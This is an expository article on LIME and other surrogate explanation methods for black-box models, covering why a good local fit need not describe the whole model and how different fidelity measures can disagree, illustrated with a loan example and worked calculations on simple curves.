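# Locality and fidelity in surrogate explanations: why a good fit near one prediction need not describe the whole model

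## What a surrogate explanation is and what is asked of it

A surrogate explanation is a simple, readable model that stands in for a complicated one. The complicated model is usually a machine learning model, such as a neural network with a great many parameters or a random forest, which combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Anyone with access can give it an input and get a prediction, but nobody can follow by eye how the input leads to the prediction, so researchers call it a black box. Under the usual definition, given in *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), a surrogate is an interpretable prediction model that approximates the complex one, and a person may interpret it in place of the black box if the two are similar enough. Whether a surrogate meets that condition depends on what counts as similar enough and on which inputs are compared.

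Suppose a bank uses a black-box model, f, to decide on loans. The model takes four features of an application (yearly income, existing debt, years in the current job and length of credit history) and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. One applicant gets a low probability and the bank turns her down. She wants to know why, while the bank's regulator wants to know how the model treats applicants in general.

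### Global and local surrogates

The bank can answer the regulator with a global surrogate, a single simple model for all inputs. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, using car-insurance pricing as its example, describes three steps: train the black box, run it on a new dataset and record its predictions, then train a readable model with those predictions as the target. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, does this in a few lines of code. It trains a neural network, collects the labels the network predicts, and fits a decision tree at most three levels deep to those labels. Such a tree would sort all the bank's applicants into at most eight groups and give everyone in a group the same answer. The tree is trained on the black box's outputs rather than on records of who repaid, so a good surrogate reproduces the black box's mistakes too.

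A local surrogate is a simple model, written g, that explains a single prediction, so each applicant gets a new one. In *ReasonX*, the user first picks the instance x, the input whose prediction needs explaining, and the software then generates a random neighbourhood of similar inputs around x to fit the tree on. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a local surrogate is meant to match the black box only within its neighbourhood, while a global one is meant to match it across the whole domain and may smooth away regions where the model behaves differently.

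Suppose income strongly affects the bank model's prediction when an applicant's credit history is long, and hardly affects it when the history is short. Our applicant has a short history. A global tree might well put income at its root, because income matters for most people. A local surrogate for her would give income a coefficient near zero. Both can be accurate, but a reader who uses the tree to explain her prediction, or the local surrogate to describe the whole model, will be wrong about how the bank's model uses income.

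A surrogate of unlimited size could copy the black box everywhere, but nobody could read it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* notes that surrogates often grow more complex as they become more faithful. Because a readable surrogate must be limited in size, we have to choose where it should fit well.

### How LIME builds a local surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), the method that most of this research examines. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, searched the Scopus database in December 2024 and found over 1,000 articles with the method's full name in the title, keywords or abstract. Ribeiro and colleagues set three requirements for any single explanation. A person must be able to understand it, which rules out a linear model with thousands of non-zero weights. It must match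 the black box near the instance, a property they call local fidelity. Finally, the method must work for any model, so it may query f but not inspect its internals.

LIME fits its surrogate to an "interpretable representation" of the input rather than to the raw input. This representation is a string of ones and zeros that record whether each readable part of the instance, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image, is present. For tabular data, a one means by default that a feature's value falls in the same quartile of the training data as its value in the instance being explained.

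For the loan, the procedure runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The program invents several thousand applicants by varying the four features.
2. **Label.** It sends each invented applicant to the black box and records the probability that comes back. It needs no record of real repayments.
3. **Weight.** It gives each invented applicant a weight between 0 and 1, which falls with distance from the real one.
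4. **Fit.** It runs a weighted linear regression of the recorded probabilities on the ones and zeros, and keeps only a few features.
5. **Read off.** The coefficients are the explanation. The applicant might see "credit history under three years: −0.21" at the top of a short list.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\hat g_x = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

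G is a family of simple models, here linear ones, and the explanation is the one with the lowest total. Each z is a sampled input in its original form, and z′ is the same input as ones and zeros. The bracket is the difference between the black box's output and the surrogate's, and squaring it makes large differences count for more. The factor in front, π<sub>x</sub>(z), is the weight from step 3. In the paper it equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. The weight is about 0.37 for a sample at distance σ and about 0.02 at twice that distance, so a smaller σ makes the surrogate more local.

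The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. It could be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues make it a hard limit by setting the penalty to zero for up to K features and to infinity for more than K. Finding the best set of K features is intractable, so they choose the features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the coefficients of the chosen features by least squares.

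The formula gives little or no weight to inputs far from x, where π<sub>x</sub> is close to zero. On those inputs, g can differ greatly from f with little effect on the objective, so a low value does not show that g matches f for the rest of the bank's applicants.

### What the software does with tables by default

How local the surrogate is in practice depends on settings that most users never change. The LIME package's documentation lists them for tabular data: 5,000 samples, features cut into quartiles, a ridge regression as the surrogate (least squares with the coefficients pulled slightly towards zero), and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, point out that this width is 75% of the largest possible distance between two strings of ones and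 zeros with one digit per feature. The reason for choosing 75% is less clear, but Stadler and colleagues suppose that it worked best in the developers' own experiments.

By default, tabular LIME draws its samples from the whole feature space rather than from the applicant's surroundings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, reconstruct the scheme from the code. For each feature separately, the program picks one of the four quartiles with equal probability, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the quartile's edges. This ignores correlations between features, so high incomes occur with long careers no more often than with short ones. If the quartiles are switched off, the program draws from a normal distribution centred on the average of the training data, unless the user chooses to centre it on the instance. Laugel, Renard and colleagues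 (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, object that such a scheme tends to let globally influential features obscure locally influential ones.

The default surrogate is local only because its samples are weighted, and the weights fall slowly as samples differ more from the applicant. The software counts the features on which a sample falls outside the applicant's quartile and gives a sample with m such mismatches a weight of exp(−m/(2σ²)). The loan example has four features, which makes σ 1.5, so a sample that mismatches on all four still has a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for a sample that mismatches on none.

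| Quartiles shared with the applicant | Weight of each sample | Expected number in 5,000 | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 20 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 234 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1,055 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 2,109 | 41% |
| 0 | 0.41 | 1,582 | 25% |

Two thirds of the influence on her explanation comes from invented people who resemble her on one feature or none. The minimum weight is 0.41 regardless of the number of features, because the kernel width grows with the largest possible distance. Stadler and colleagues report the opposite problem, that many samples get a weight barely above zero, but they don't group feature values into quartiles, so their distances have no upper bound.

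The quartiles also change what a coefficient means. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, apart from sampling noise, the explanation depends on the instance only through the quartiles it falls in, so two applicants who share all four get the same explanation even if the black box treats them differently. They also show that, as the kernel becomes very wide, the coefficient for income tends to the black box's average output over samples in the applicant's income quartile minus its average over samples outside it, with all other features free to vary. The default kernel is fairly near that limit. With four features, its weighting raises the effective share of samples in the applicant's income quartile from 25% to only 29%, so a nominally local explanation can be closer to a statement about applicants in general.

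LIME draws new random samples on each run, so its explanation of the same prediction can change. Stadler and colleagues call this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. With few samples or a small neighbourhood, a feature can count in an applicant's favour in one run and against her in the next. So users now ask for stability as well as readability and fidelity.

### Two different conflicts between locality and fidelity

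Ribeiro and colleagues state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since features that matter across the model may not matter near one instance, and vice versa. They illustrate their method with a straight line through one part of a curved decision boundary, which their caption calls "locally (but not globally) faithful". They chose to approximate the model locally because they thought this much more feasible than approximating the entire black box, as earlier methods had done. In their view, a global approximation made it hard to keep a good fit near any one instance. To give an overall view of a model, they proposed showing the user several explanations, chosen to cover its important features.

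They also wrote that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested that the software estimate the fit on its own samples and show the user the result.

They write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true of a surrogate that matches the black box at every input, but readable surrogates rarely do, and people usually judge them by their average agreement with it. A tree that agrees with the bank's model on 95 applicants in 100 has high global fidelity by most standards, but it may disagree with the model on the applicant who was turned down.

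Later papers describe a conflict between locality and fidelity, a phrase that covers two separate claims. The first is that a surrogate that fits well near the instance misrepresents the model elsewhere, which follows directly from what Ribeiro and colleagues said. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* gives a small example using a random forest trained on data that follow a wave. With a kernel width of 0.08, the surrogate at one chosen point has a slope of −4.5, which matches the curve there. With a width of 2, the slope is 0.64, which is about right for the wave as a whole but has the wrong sign at that point. How serious this is depends on the black box; if the forest had learned a straight line, the same surrogate would have fit both near the point and overall.

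The second claim is that the local fit breaks down when the neighbourhood becomes very small. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME can return coefficients of zero as σ shrinks. They call this the "locality-fidelity paradox" because local surrogates are justified by the idea that a black box looks simpler the closer one gets. This can happen in the loan table because a very narrow kernel gives weight only to the 20 or so samples in the top row. Those samples are identical when written as ones and zeros, so the regression has no differences in the inputs from which to estimate coefficients.

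*Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey of LIME variants, lists locality and fidelity as separate problems but adds that they are closely linked. The two conflicts between them are easy to confuse, but they have different causes. A surrogate that fits well near one applicant can mislead about distant ones because of the black box's shape and the surrogate's simplicity, and this would remain true with unlimited samples and a perfect fit. Coefficients can vanish at a tiny kernel width largely because of how the program draws and weights its samples, and Gaudel and colleagues propose to avoid this by sampling close to the instance. (Even that may not help with a random forest, since its output is flat over small regions and the correct local slope is zero.) The evidence for each conflict therefore has to be judged separately. Vanishing coefficients do not show that a well-fitted surrogate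 misleads about distant applicants, and a surrogate that fails on distant applicants may still have fitted its own neighbourhood well.

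## How fidelity is measured near an instance and across the model

A fidelity score is a single number that measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black box's on some set of inputs. Researchers have defined many of these scores, often under the same name, and two of them can give very different results for the same surrogate. A claim that a surrogate is faithful is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and inputs used to compute the score.

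### Squared error and R-squared

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, use the term neighbourhood fidelity for the average squared difference between the two models near an instance:

$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\bigl[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\bigr]$$

Here N<sub>x</sub> is a probability distribution over inputs near x, and the formula gives the expected squared difference for an input drawn from it. A lower value means a better fit, despite the name. Because the differences are squared, as in LIME's loss, a difference of 0.2 counts as much as four of 0.1.

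A fidelity score depends on the black box as well as the surrogate. When Plumb and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty for being hard to fit locally, the fidelity of the explanations improved by at least 25%, and the networks were generally no less accurate. The score also depends on the units of the prediction. A typical error of 0.1 is large for a repayment probability but trivial for a house price in dollars.

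R-squared removes the units by dividing the error by the black box's own variation over the samples:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

The z<sub>i</sub> are the samples, the w<sub>i</sub> are their weights, and f̄ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that does no better than always predicting f̄ scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Using the kernel weights for the w<sub>i</sub> makes the fit near the instance count most, while setting them all to 1 counts every sample equally, regardless of its distance from the instance.

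Weighted and unweighted fidelity scores can lead to different conclusions about the same surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) fits its surrogates with a distance-weighted loss but scores them with the unweighted formula. Errors on distant samples can therefore lower a surrogate's score, even though those samples had little influence on the fit.

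Squared error and R-squared can also disagree with each other, and a small example shows how. Suppose the black box is f(x) = x², the instance is x = 0, and the samples are uniform on [−h, h]. The curve is symmetric, so tilting a line can improve the fit on one side only by worsening it more on the other. The best line is therefore flat, at the average of x², which is h²/3. Its mean squared error is

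$$\mathbb{E}[x^4] - \bigl(\mathbb{E}[x^2]\bigr)^2 = \frac{h^4}{5} - \frac{h^4}{9} = \frac{4h^4}{45}.$$

The surrogate's mean squared error equals the variance of the black box's outputs, so the fraction in the R-squared formula is 1 and R-squared is 0 for every h. When h falls from 1 to 0.1, the mean squared error drops from 0.089 to 0.0000089, but R-squared stays at 0.

The surrogate's slope at x = 0 is correct despite the low R-squared, because the true slope there is also zero. An R-squared near 0 can mean that the black box is too curved for a line to fit well, or that it has no slope for a line to match. If we move the instance to x = 0.5 and keep h at 0.1, the squared error is still 0.0000089, but R-squared is 0.997 because the curve now rises across the neighbourhood. If the black box gives the same output for every sample, as a random forest can in a small region, the denominator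 is zero and R-squared is undefined, even though a flat surrogate would be exactly right.

### Agreement on labels

The bank's applicant may care less about her exact probability than about which side of the cut-off it falls on. Laugel and colleagues measure this with a score they call Local Fidelity:

$$\mathrm{LocalFid}(x, g) = \mathrm{Acc}_{z \in V_x}\bigl(f(z),\, g(z)\bigr)$$

V<sub>x</sub> is a sphere centred on the instance. Its radius is a percentage of the distance from the instance to the farthest point in the dataset. The evaluator draws new points uniformly inside the sphere, gets a label for each from both models, and computes a measure of accuracy, which can be the share of matching labels or the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other.

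A surrogate does well on this score if it puts the decision boundary in roughly the right place, even if its probabilities are poor. But the score only measures this if the sphere contains part of the boundary. If every point in the sphere has the same label, a surrogate that always returns that label gets 100% without locating the boundary, and the AUC is undefined.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, present LEAF, a software package that scores local linear explanations in several ways. LEAF measures local fidelity as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for one class, over random inputs around the instance. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models*, object that most samples close to an instance share a class, which unbalances the F1 score,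 and that outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a full disagreement although they are nearly equal. They instead average the distance between the surrogate's and the black box's output probabilities over the neighbourhood, a measure closer to squared error.

### Agreement at the instance alone

LEAF also includes a measure called local concordance, which looks at only one input:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - |f(x) - g(x)|\bigr)$$

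The surrogate g in this formula keeps only the K features that the user sees. This matters for SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory. In theory, SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the prediction, but only if the user keeps all of them.

Amparore and colleagues give an example in which their two measures rank LIME and SHAP in opposite orders. The black box is a random forest that predicts whether someone is a frequent caffeine user from ten traits, including personality traits, and it gives one person a probability of 0.72. The researchers ran each method 50 times on this person and kept four features.

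| Method | Local fidelity (F1 near the instance) | Local concordance (the instance only) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.762 | 0.78 |
| SHAP | 0.375 | 0.949 |

Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that local fidelity may favour LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to the same kind of neighbourhood that the measure uses. By the same reasoning, concordance favours SHAP, because SHAP's full explanation matches the prediction by design.

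Concordance is also easy to satisfy. Any linear surrogate that matches the black box's output at x gets a perfect score, even if all its slopes have the wrong sign. Plumb and colleagues report a squared-error version, called point fidelity, but note the objection that it can mislead because it does not test whether the explanation holds for neighbouring inputs.

LEAF also scores prescriptivity, which measures how useful an explanation is as advice on changing the outcome. The program finds the nearest point on the surrogate's decision boundary and checks whether the black box's output there is close to the cut-off. In one example, chosen because it works well, changing three features of a fictional heart patient lowers the black box's risk estimate from 0.81 to about 0.49. In the caffeine example, SHAP had the better prescriptivity even though its local fidelity, measured by F1 score, was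 0.375. A poor F1 score near the instance therefore does not rule out useful advice.

We can apply all of these measures except F1 and prescriptivity to the best line for f(x) = x², treating the output as a probability with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Instance | h | Mean squared error | R-squared | Concordance | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.667 | 71% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0000089 | 0 | 0.997 | 100% |
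| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0000089 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 100% |

In the middle row, a reader who saw only R-squared would throw away an explanation that is almost exactly right.

### Neighbourhood fidelity and its mirrored version

The measures so far grade one surrogate. To grade a method that makes a new surrogate for every instance, researchers average over instances. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, write the usual average, and a mirrored version of their own, as follows:

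$$\mathrm{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x') - g_x(x'))^2\bigr]$$

$$\mathrm{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr]$$

D is the distribution of real data, and g<sub>x</sub> is the surrogate made for x. In Li and colleagues' terms, the source is the input the surrogate is made for, and the target is the input it is tested on. To measure ordinary neighbourhood fidelity, the bank would pick a real applicant, fit a surrogate for her, and test it on invented applicants like her. For the mirrored version, it would also start with a real applicant and invent similar ones, but it would fit a surrogate for each invented applicant and test how well those surrogates predict the black box's output for the real one.

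The swap is meant to make the targets real data. Adding noise to each feature separately, like LIME's default sampling, produces combinations that hardly ever occur. A black box can behave erratically on such inputs because its training data contained nothing like them. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity can therefore favour a surrogate that copies erratic behaviour no real applicant will meet over one that fits better where applicants actually are. The mirrored score also has a drawback, which is that it tests surrogates made for invented applicants rather than for the real person who wants an explanation.

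Both measures are averages over many surrogates. A low value means that the surrogates fit well on average in their own neighbourhoods, but any one of them may still match the black box poorly across the data, so neither measures global fidelity. A low value also becomes trivially easy to achieve as the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point, where a simple function can always match the black box with no error, as Li and colleagues observe.

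### Features the black box is known to use

A surrogate can reproduce a decision for the wrong reasons. *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* makes this objection to scores based on the black box's final decision, and proposes to test explanations on synthetic classifiers whose reasons are known in advance. With T as the set of features the classifier really uses and S as the set the explanation lists,

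$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

An explanation loses precision when it lists irrelevant features and recall when it omits relevant ones. Ribeiro and colleagues used recall to test LIME on reviews of books and DVDs. They trained two readable classifiers, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, that each used at most ten words from any review, and they set LIME to select ten. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used.

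Recall alone makes this test lenient because it doesn't penalize an explanation for including irrelevant features. If a classifier uses four words in a review, a ten-word explanation that contains all four has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 40%. Neither measure checks the sign or size of a coefficient, so an explanation could score perfectly on both and still show a feature raising the prediction when it actually lowers it. Both measures also require knowing which features the model uses, and this is rarely known for the models that people most want to explain.

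### Three choices that change a score

A surrogate's fidelity score can change with the radius at which it is measured. Laugel and colleagues found that LIME's fidelity was lower close to the instance than farther out. Researchers measure fidelity at very different radii. Plumb and colleagues add noise of width 0.1 to features scaled to a variance of 1, whereas LEAF's noise is as wide as each feature's spread in the training data, so many of its "local" samples lie far from the instance. The score also depends on the number of features. In a ten-dimensional sphere, only about one in 1,000 uniform samples lies within half the radius, so the score mostly reflects agreement near the edge.

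Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating LIME's fit on the samples used to fit the surrogate, rather than on new ones. This can be misleading when there are few samples, although it is harmless when there are many. If the black box's outputs were pure noise, a regression on ten features would have an expected R-squared of about 0.53 on the 20 samples it was fitted to, compared with 0.002 on 5,000. A very narrow kernel can have the same effect because it gives only a few samples significant weight.

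LIME can avoid overfitting its local explanations by drawing more samples, but methods that reuse a fixed set of real data, such as MAPLE, cannot. Li and colleagues measured the effect on several standard regression datasets. They split held-out data in half, fitted linear explanations to one half and scored them on both. As the neighbourhood widened, the error on the fitted half rose steadily, but the error on the other half fell over part of the range. Judging by the fitted half alone would therefore always favour the narrowest neighbourhood, even where a wider one predicts the black box better on new inputs.

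New samples do not help if they are unrealistic. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) examined a classifier of newsgroup posts, for which LIME makes samples by deleting random words. They tested whether these samples and the nearest real posts could have come from the same distribution. The test rejected this for 417 of 717 posts with two real neighbours per post, and for all 717 with 20. The black box's outputs on the two sets also differed for 239 posts with two neighbours and 515 with 20.

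Some of this shift is expected, because posts with words missing differ from whole ones and a statistical test detects small differences more easily as samples accumulate. Rahnama and Boström found that a larger shift went with lower fidelity only in some cases. Their results show clearly that LIME's samples differ from real posts, but less clearly that its explanations are worse as a result. Real data can't always be used instead, because an instance may have few close neighbours and, as Laugel and colleagues point out, whoever explains the model may not have access to its training data.

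### Why a local R-squared gives no information about global fidelity

A local R-squared compares the surrogate with the black box only on samples from the neighbourhood. If two black boxes agree inside the neighbourhood but differ everywhere outside it, the same surrogate gets the same local R-squared for both, though it may match one of them everywhere and the other only inside the neighbourhood. A local R-squared, however high, therefore does not guarantee any minimum level of global fidelity. It also does not measure the local mass, which is the share of real inputs that fall in the neighbourhood.

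The curve f(x) = x² shows how much local and global fidelity can differ. The line fitted around x = 0.5 with h = 0.1 has a local R-squared of 0.997. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, the same line's R-squared is about −7.5, far worse than always predicting the curve's average. On the left half of the range, the line slopes up while the curve slopes down.

A surrogate that fits well across the whole model can also fit badly near one instance. The function f(x) = x − 0.05 sin(50x) rises overall with small ripples, and the best straight line over [−1, 1] has an R-squared of about 0.996. At x = 0, the function has a slope of −1.5, while the line has a slope of about 1. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes the same danger in statistical models of mixed populations, where a trend that fits the pooled data can be reversed within every subgroup. Such reversals are a reason to report local and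 global scores separately.

### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about the world

All these measures, whether local or global, take the black box as the standard. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asks whether a surrogate that meets this standard also captures what makes the black box a good predictor. His linearity score is the global R-squared of the best linear surrogate g for a neural network f:

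$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The comparison on each dataset covers three models: the network, a linear surrogate trained to copy the network, and a linear baseline trained directly on the true outcomes. The first dataset, whose outcomes follow x·sin(x) plus a little noise, is a check on the score itself. The second records people's medical insurance costs.

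| Dataset | Linearity score | Network's R-squared on true outcomes | Linear baseline's | Surrogate's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | about −0.01 | about −0.01 |
| Medical insurance | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, which most people would call a faithful copy, but it predicts actual costs less accurately than both the network and the simple baseline. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage comes from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate leaves out.

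A linear surrogate cannot predict the outcomes better than the best linear model, so it loses whatever the network gains from curves and interactions, even if those account for only a few per cent of the network's output. This explains the gap between the network and the baseline, 0.87 against 0.78. The gap between the baseline and the surrogate, 0.78 against 0.67, needs another explanation. If both were exact least-squares fits on the same data, they would differ only by the part of the network's error that is linear in the features. That part would have to make up 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network leaves unexplained, so a linear correction would remove most of the network's error. This seems unlikely for a trained network, and differences in fitting or data may account for some of the gap.

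Eshbaugh's third test uses California house prices. He trained the models on the middle 80% of homes by income and tested them on the richest and poorest tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in the middle group and among the richest homes, so the surrogate copied the network about equally well in both. But the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle group, where its typical error was 0.199 higher, and more accurately among the richest homes, where its error was 0.086 lower.

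Among the poorest homes, the linearity score fell to 0.29, which Eshbaugh takes as a sign that the network is highly non-linear there. The low score may also be the flat-point effect on a larger scale. If the network's predictions vary little among these homes, R-squared will be low even when the surrogate's errors are small. We would need the squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's predictions to tell which explanation is right.

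## Mathematical proofs about fitting one simple model to several regions

Suppose the black box is f(x) = x² on [−1, 1], and we want to explain its output at x = 0.5, which is 0.25. We can fit the best straight line to a narrow neighbourhood ([0.4, 0.6]), a wider one ([0, 1]), or the whole range. The table gives each line's mean squared error over evenly spread inputs.

| Line fitted on | Best line | Error on [0.4, 0.6] | Error on [−1, 1] |
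|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | x − 0.247 | 0.0000089 | 0.759 |
| [0, 1] | x − 0.167 | 0.0064 | 0.672 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.333 | 0.0097 | 0.089 |

The narrow line fits almost perfectly near the instance, where the flat line is the worst of the three. Over the whole range, the flat line fits best and the narrow line worst. A reader would conclude from the narrow line that raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and from the flat line that x makes no difference.

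To derive these figures, let c be the midpoint of the interval, h half its width, and u = x − c. Then x² = c² + 2cu + u². The first two terms already form a straight line, and the best line for u² is flat at its average, h²/3. The best line for the whole curve is therefore

$$g(x) = c^2 + \frac{h^2}{3} + 2c\,(x - c).$$

Its slope is 2c, which is 1 for both intervals centred on 0.5 and 0 for the interval centred on 0. Its error on its own interval is 4h⁴/45, as in the previous section.

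For any line sx + b, wherever it was fitted, the error over the whole range is

$$\frac{4}{45} + \frac{s^2}{3} + \left(b - \frac{1}{3}\right)^2.$$

The best line still has an error of 4/45. The term s²/3 is the error added by any slope, because the curve falls as much as it rises over the range, and the last term is the error added when the line is too high or too low on average. For the narrow line, the three terms are 0.089, 0.333 and 0.336. The other two lines both have a height of 1/3 at x = 0.5, which is 0.08 above the curve's average on [0.4, 0.6] and adds 0.0064 to each line's error near the instance. The flat line has a further error of 0.0033 there because it doesn't follow the curve's slope.

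Changing the intercept does not remove the conflict. A line with the correct slope at the instance, s = 1, has an error of at least 4/45 + 1/3 = 0.422 over the whole range, nearly five times the flat line's error.

Taylor's theorem explains why the narrow line fits so well. If f has a second derivative, then

$$f(x) = f(x_0) + f'(x_0)(x - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)(x - x_0)^2$$

for some ξ between x₀ and x. The first two terms on the right are the tangent line at x₀, so the last term is the tangent's error. If the second derivative is never larger than M in size within a distance h of x₀, the squared error there is at most M²h⁴/4. Halving h cuts this limit by a factor of 16. Every function with a bounded second derivative gets this benefit, however complicated it is elsewhere, so a tiny error in a tiny neighbourhood is weak evidence that a black box is simple. Random forests do not get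 it, because their outputs jump.

Taylor's theorem limits a tangent line's error near the point of tangency but does not show that the line fits badly far away. To show that, we need to know that the function keeps curving. If its second derivative is at least κ > 0 everywhere, the tangent's error at distance r from that point is at least κr²/2. The second derivative of x² is 2, so its tangent at x = 0.5 has an error of 2.25 at x = −1.

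### Eight explanation methods as local approximations

Many explanation methods depend on a neighbourhood in the same way, including some that do not look like line fitting. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all solve a problem they call local function approximation:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\bigl[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\bigr]$$

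Here ξ is random noise that turns the instance x₀ into a neighbour, Z is the distribution of that noise, and ℓ is a loss whose average is zero only if f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. All eight methods use the family of linear models as G and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | Neighbours of the instance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | The instance plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
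| SmoothGrad | The instance plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from zero to the instance | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | Points on that line, as they close in on the instance | Gradient matching |
| LIME | The instance with random features set to zero, weighted by LIME's kernel | Squared error |
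| KernelSHAP | The same, weighted by a kernel that yields Shapley values | Squared error |
| Occlusion | The instance with one feature at a time set to zero | Squared error |

A model's gradient is the list of its slopes, one for each feature. The gradient-matching loss is the squared difference between the gradients of f and g. This loss determines the slopes of g but not its height, so any agreement between f and g holds only up to an added constant.

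SmoothGrad illustrates the equivalence. The method averages the black box's gradient over noisy copies of the instance. A linear g has the same gradient w everywhere, so the loss is the average squared distance between w and the black box's gradient at each copy. The mean of those gradients minimises this loss, so the best w is the average that SmoothGrad computes. Han and colleagues also show that, with Gaussian noise and many samples, squared error leads to the same w, so C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation.

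We can check this on the curve x², whose gradient is 2x. Its average gradient is 1 over [0.4, 0.6] and 0 over [−1, 1], the same slopes that least squares gave. Two people using the same gradient-based method on the same prediction could therefore disagree about whether x matters if they chose different amounts of noise.

The match with LIME is less exact in practice because the equivalence covers a version that sets features to zero, whereas LIME's software for tabular data samples from quartiles by default. Han and colleagues also point out that LIME compares a surrogate that takes binary inputs with a black box that may take continuous ones, which is not function approximation in their strict sense.

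### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues go on to prove what they call a no free lunch theorem for explanation methods. It depends on the distance between the black box and the family of simple models:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

This distance is the smallest worst-case loss that any of the simple models achieves, where a model's worst-case loss is its largest loss on any input. For x² with squared error, the best line is flat at 0.5. Its largest error is 0.5, at −1, 0 and 1, so the distance is 0.5² = 0.25.

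Under the theorem, if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout some neighbourhood of the instance, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

To prove this, we take the new neighbourhood to be the straight line segment from the instance to the input where g* has its largest loss. The largest loss on this segment is then the largest loss g* has anywhere. It cannot be smaller than the distance, which is the lowest value that any simple model's largest loss can take. For the line fitted on [0.4, 0.6], the worst input is x = −1, where the line gives about −1.25 and the curve gives 1. The new neighbourhood is [−1, 0.5], and the largest squared error in it is 5.05, well above 0.25.

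Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood. The x² example supports this, because the line that fits best near the instance has a different slope from the line that fits best overall. But the theorem is weaker than its name suggests.

The proof never uses the assumption that g* fits well near the instance, and ε does not appear in the conclusion. The result holds for every line, including the flat one fitted to the whole range, whose largest squared error is 0.44. The result therefore does not show that improving the local fit makes the fit elsewhere worse. The x² calculation shows this only for that function.

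The theorem also concerns the largest loss rather than the average. Suppose f(x) = x from −1 to 1, except on a stretch of width 0.001 near −0.9, where f(x) = x + 1. The distance is still 0.25, because any line must be off by at least half the height of the jump on one side of it. Yet the line g(x) = x has a mean squared error of only 0.0005 over the whole range and an R-squared above 0.99, so most people would call it an excellent global surrogate. For the bank, the worst input might be a combination of income, debt and career length that no applicant has ever had.

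The theorem gives no useful lower bound on the loss when the black box is itself a simple model, because the distance is then zero and the theorem guarantees only a loss of at least zero. A linear surrogate, for example, can match a linear black box everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case to test explanation methods. They argue that if f is in the family G, a good method should be able to recover it.

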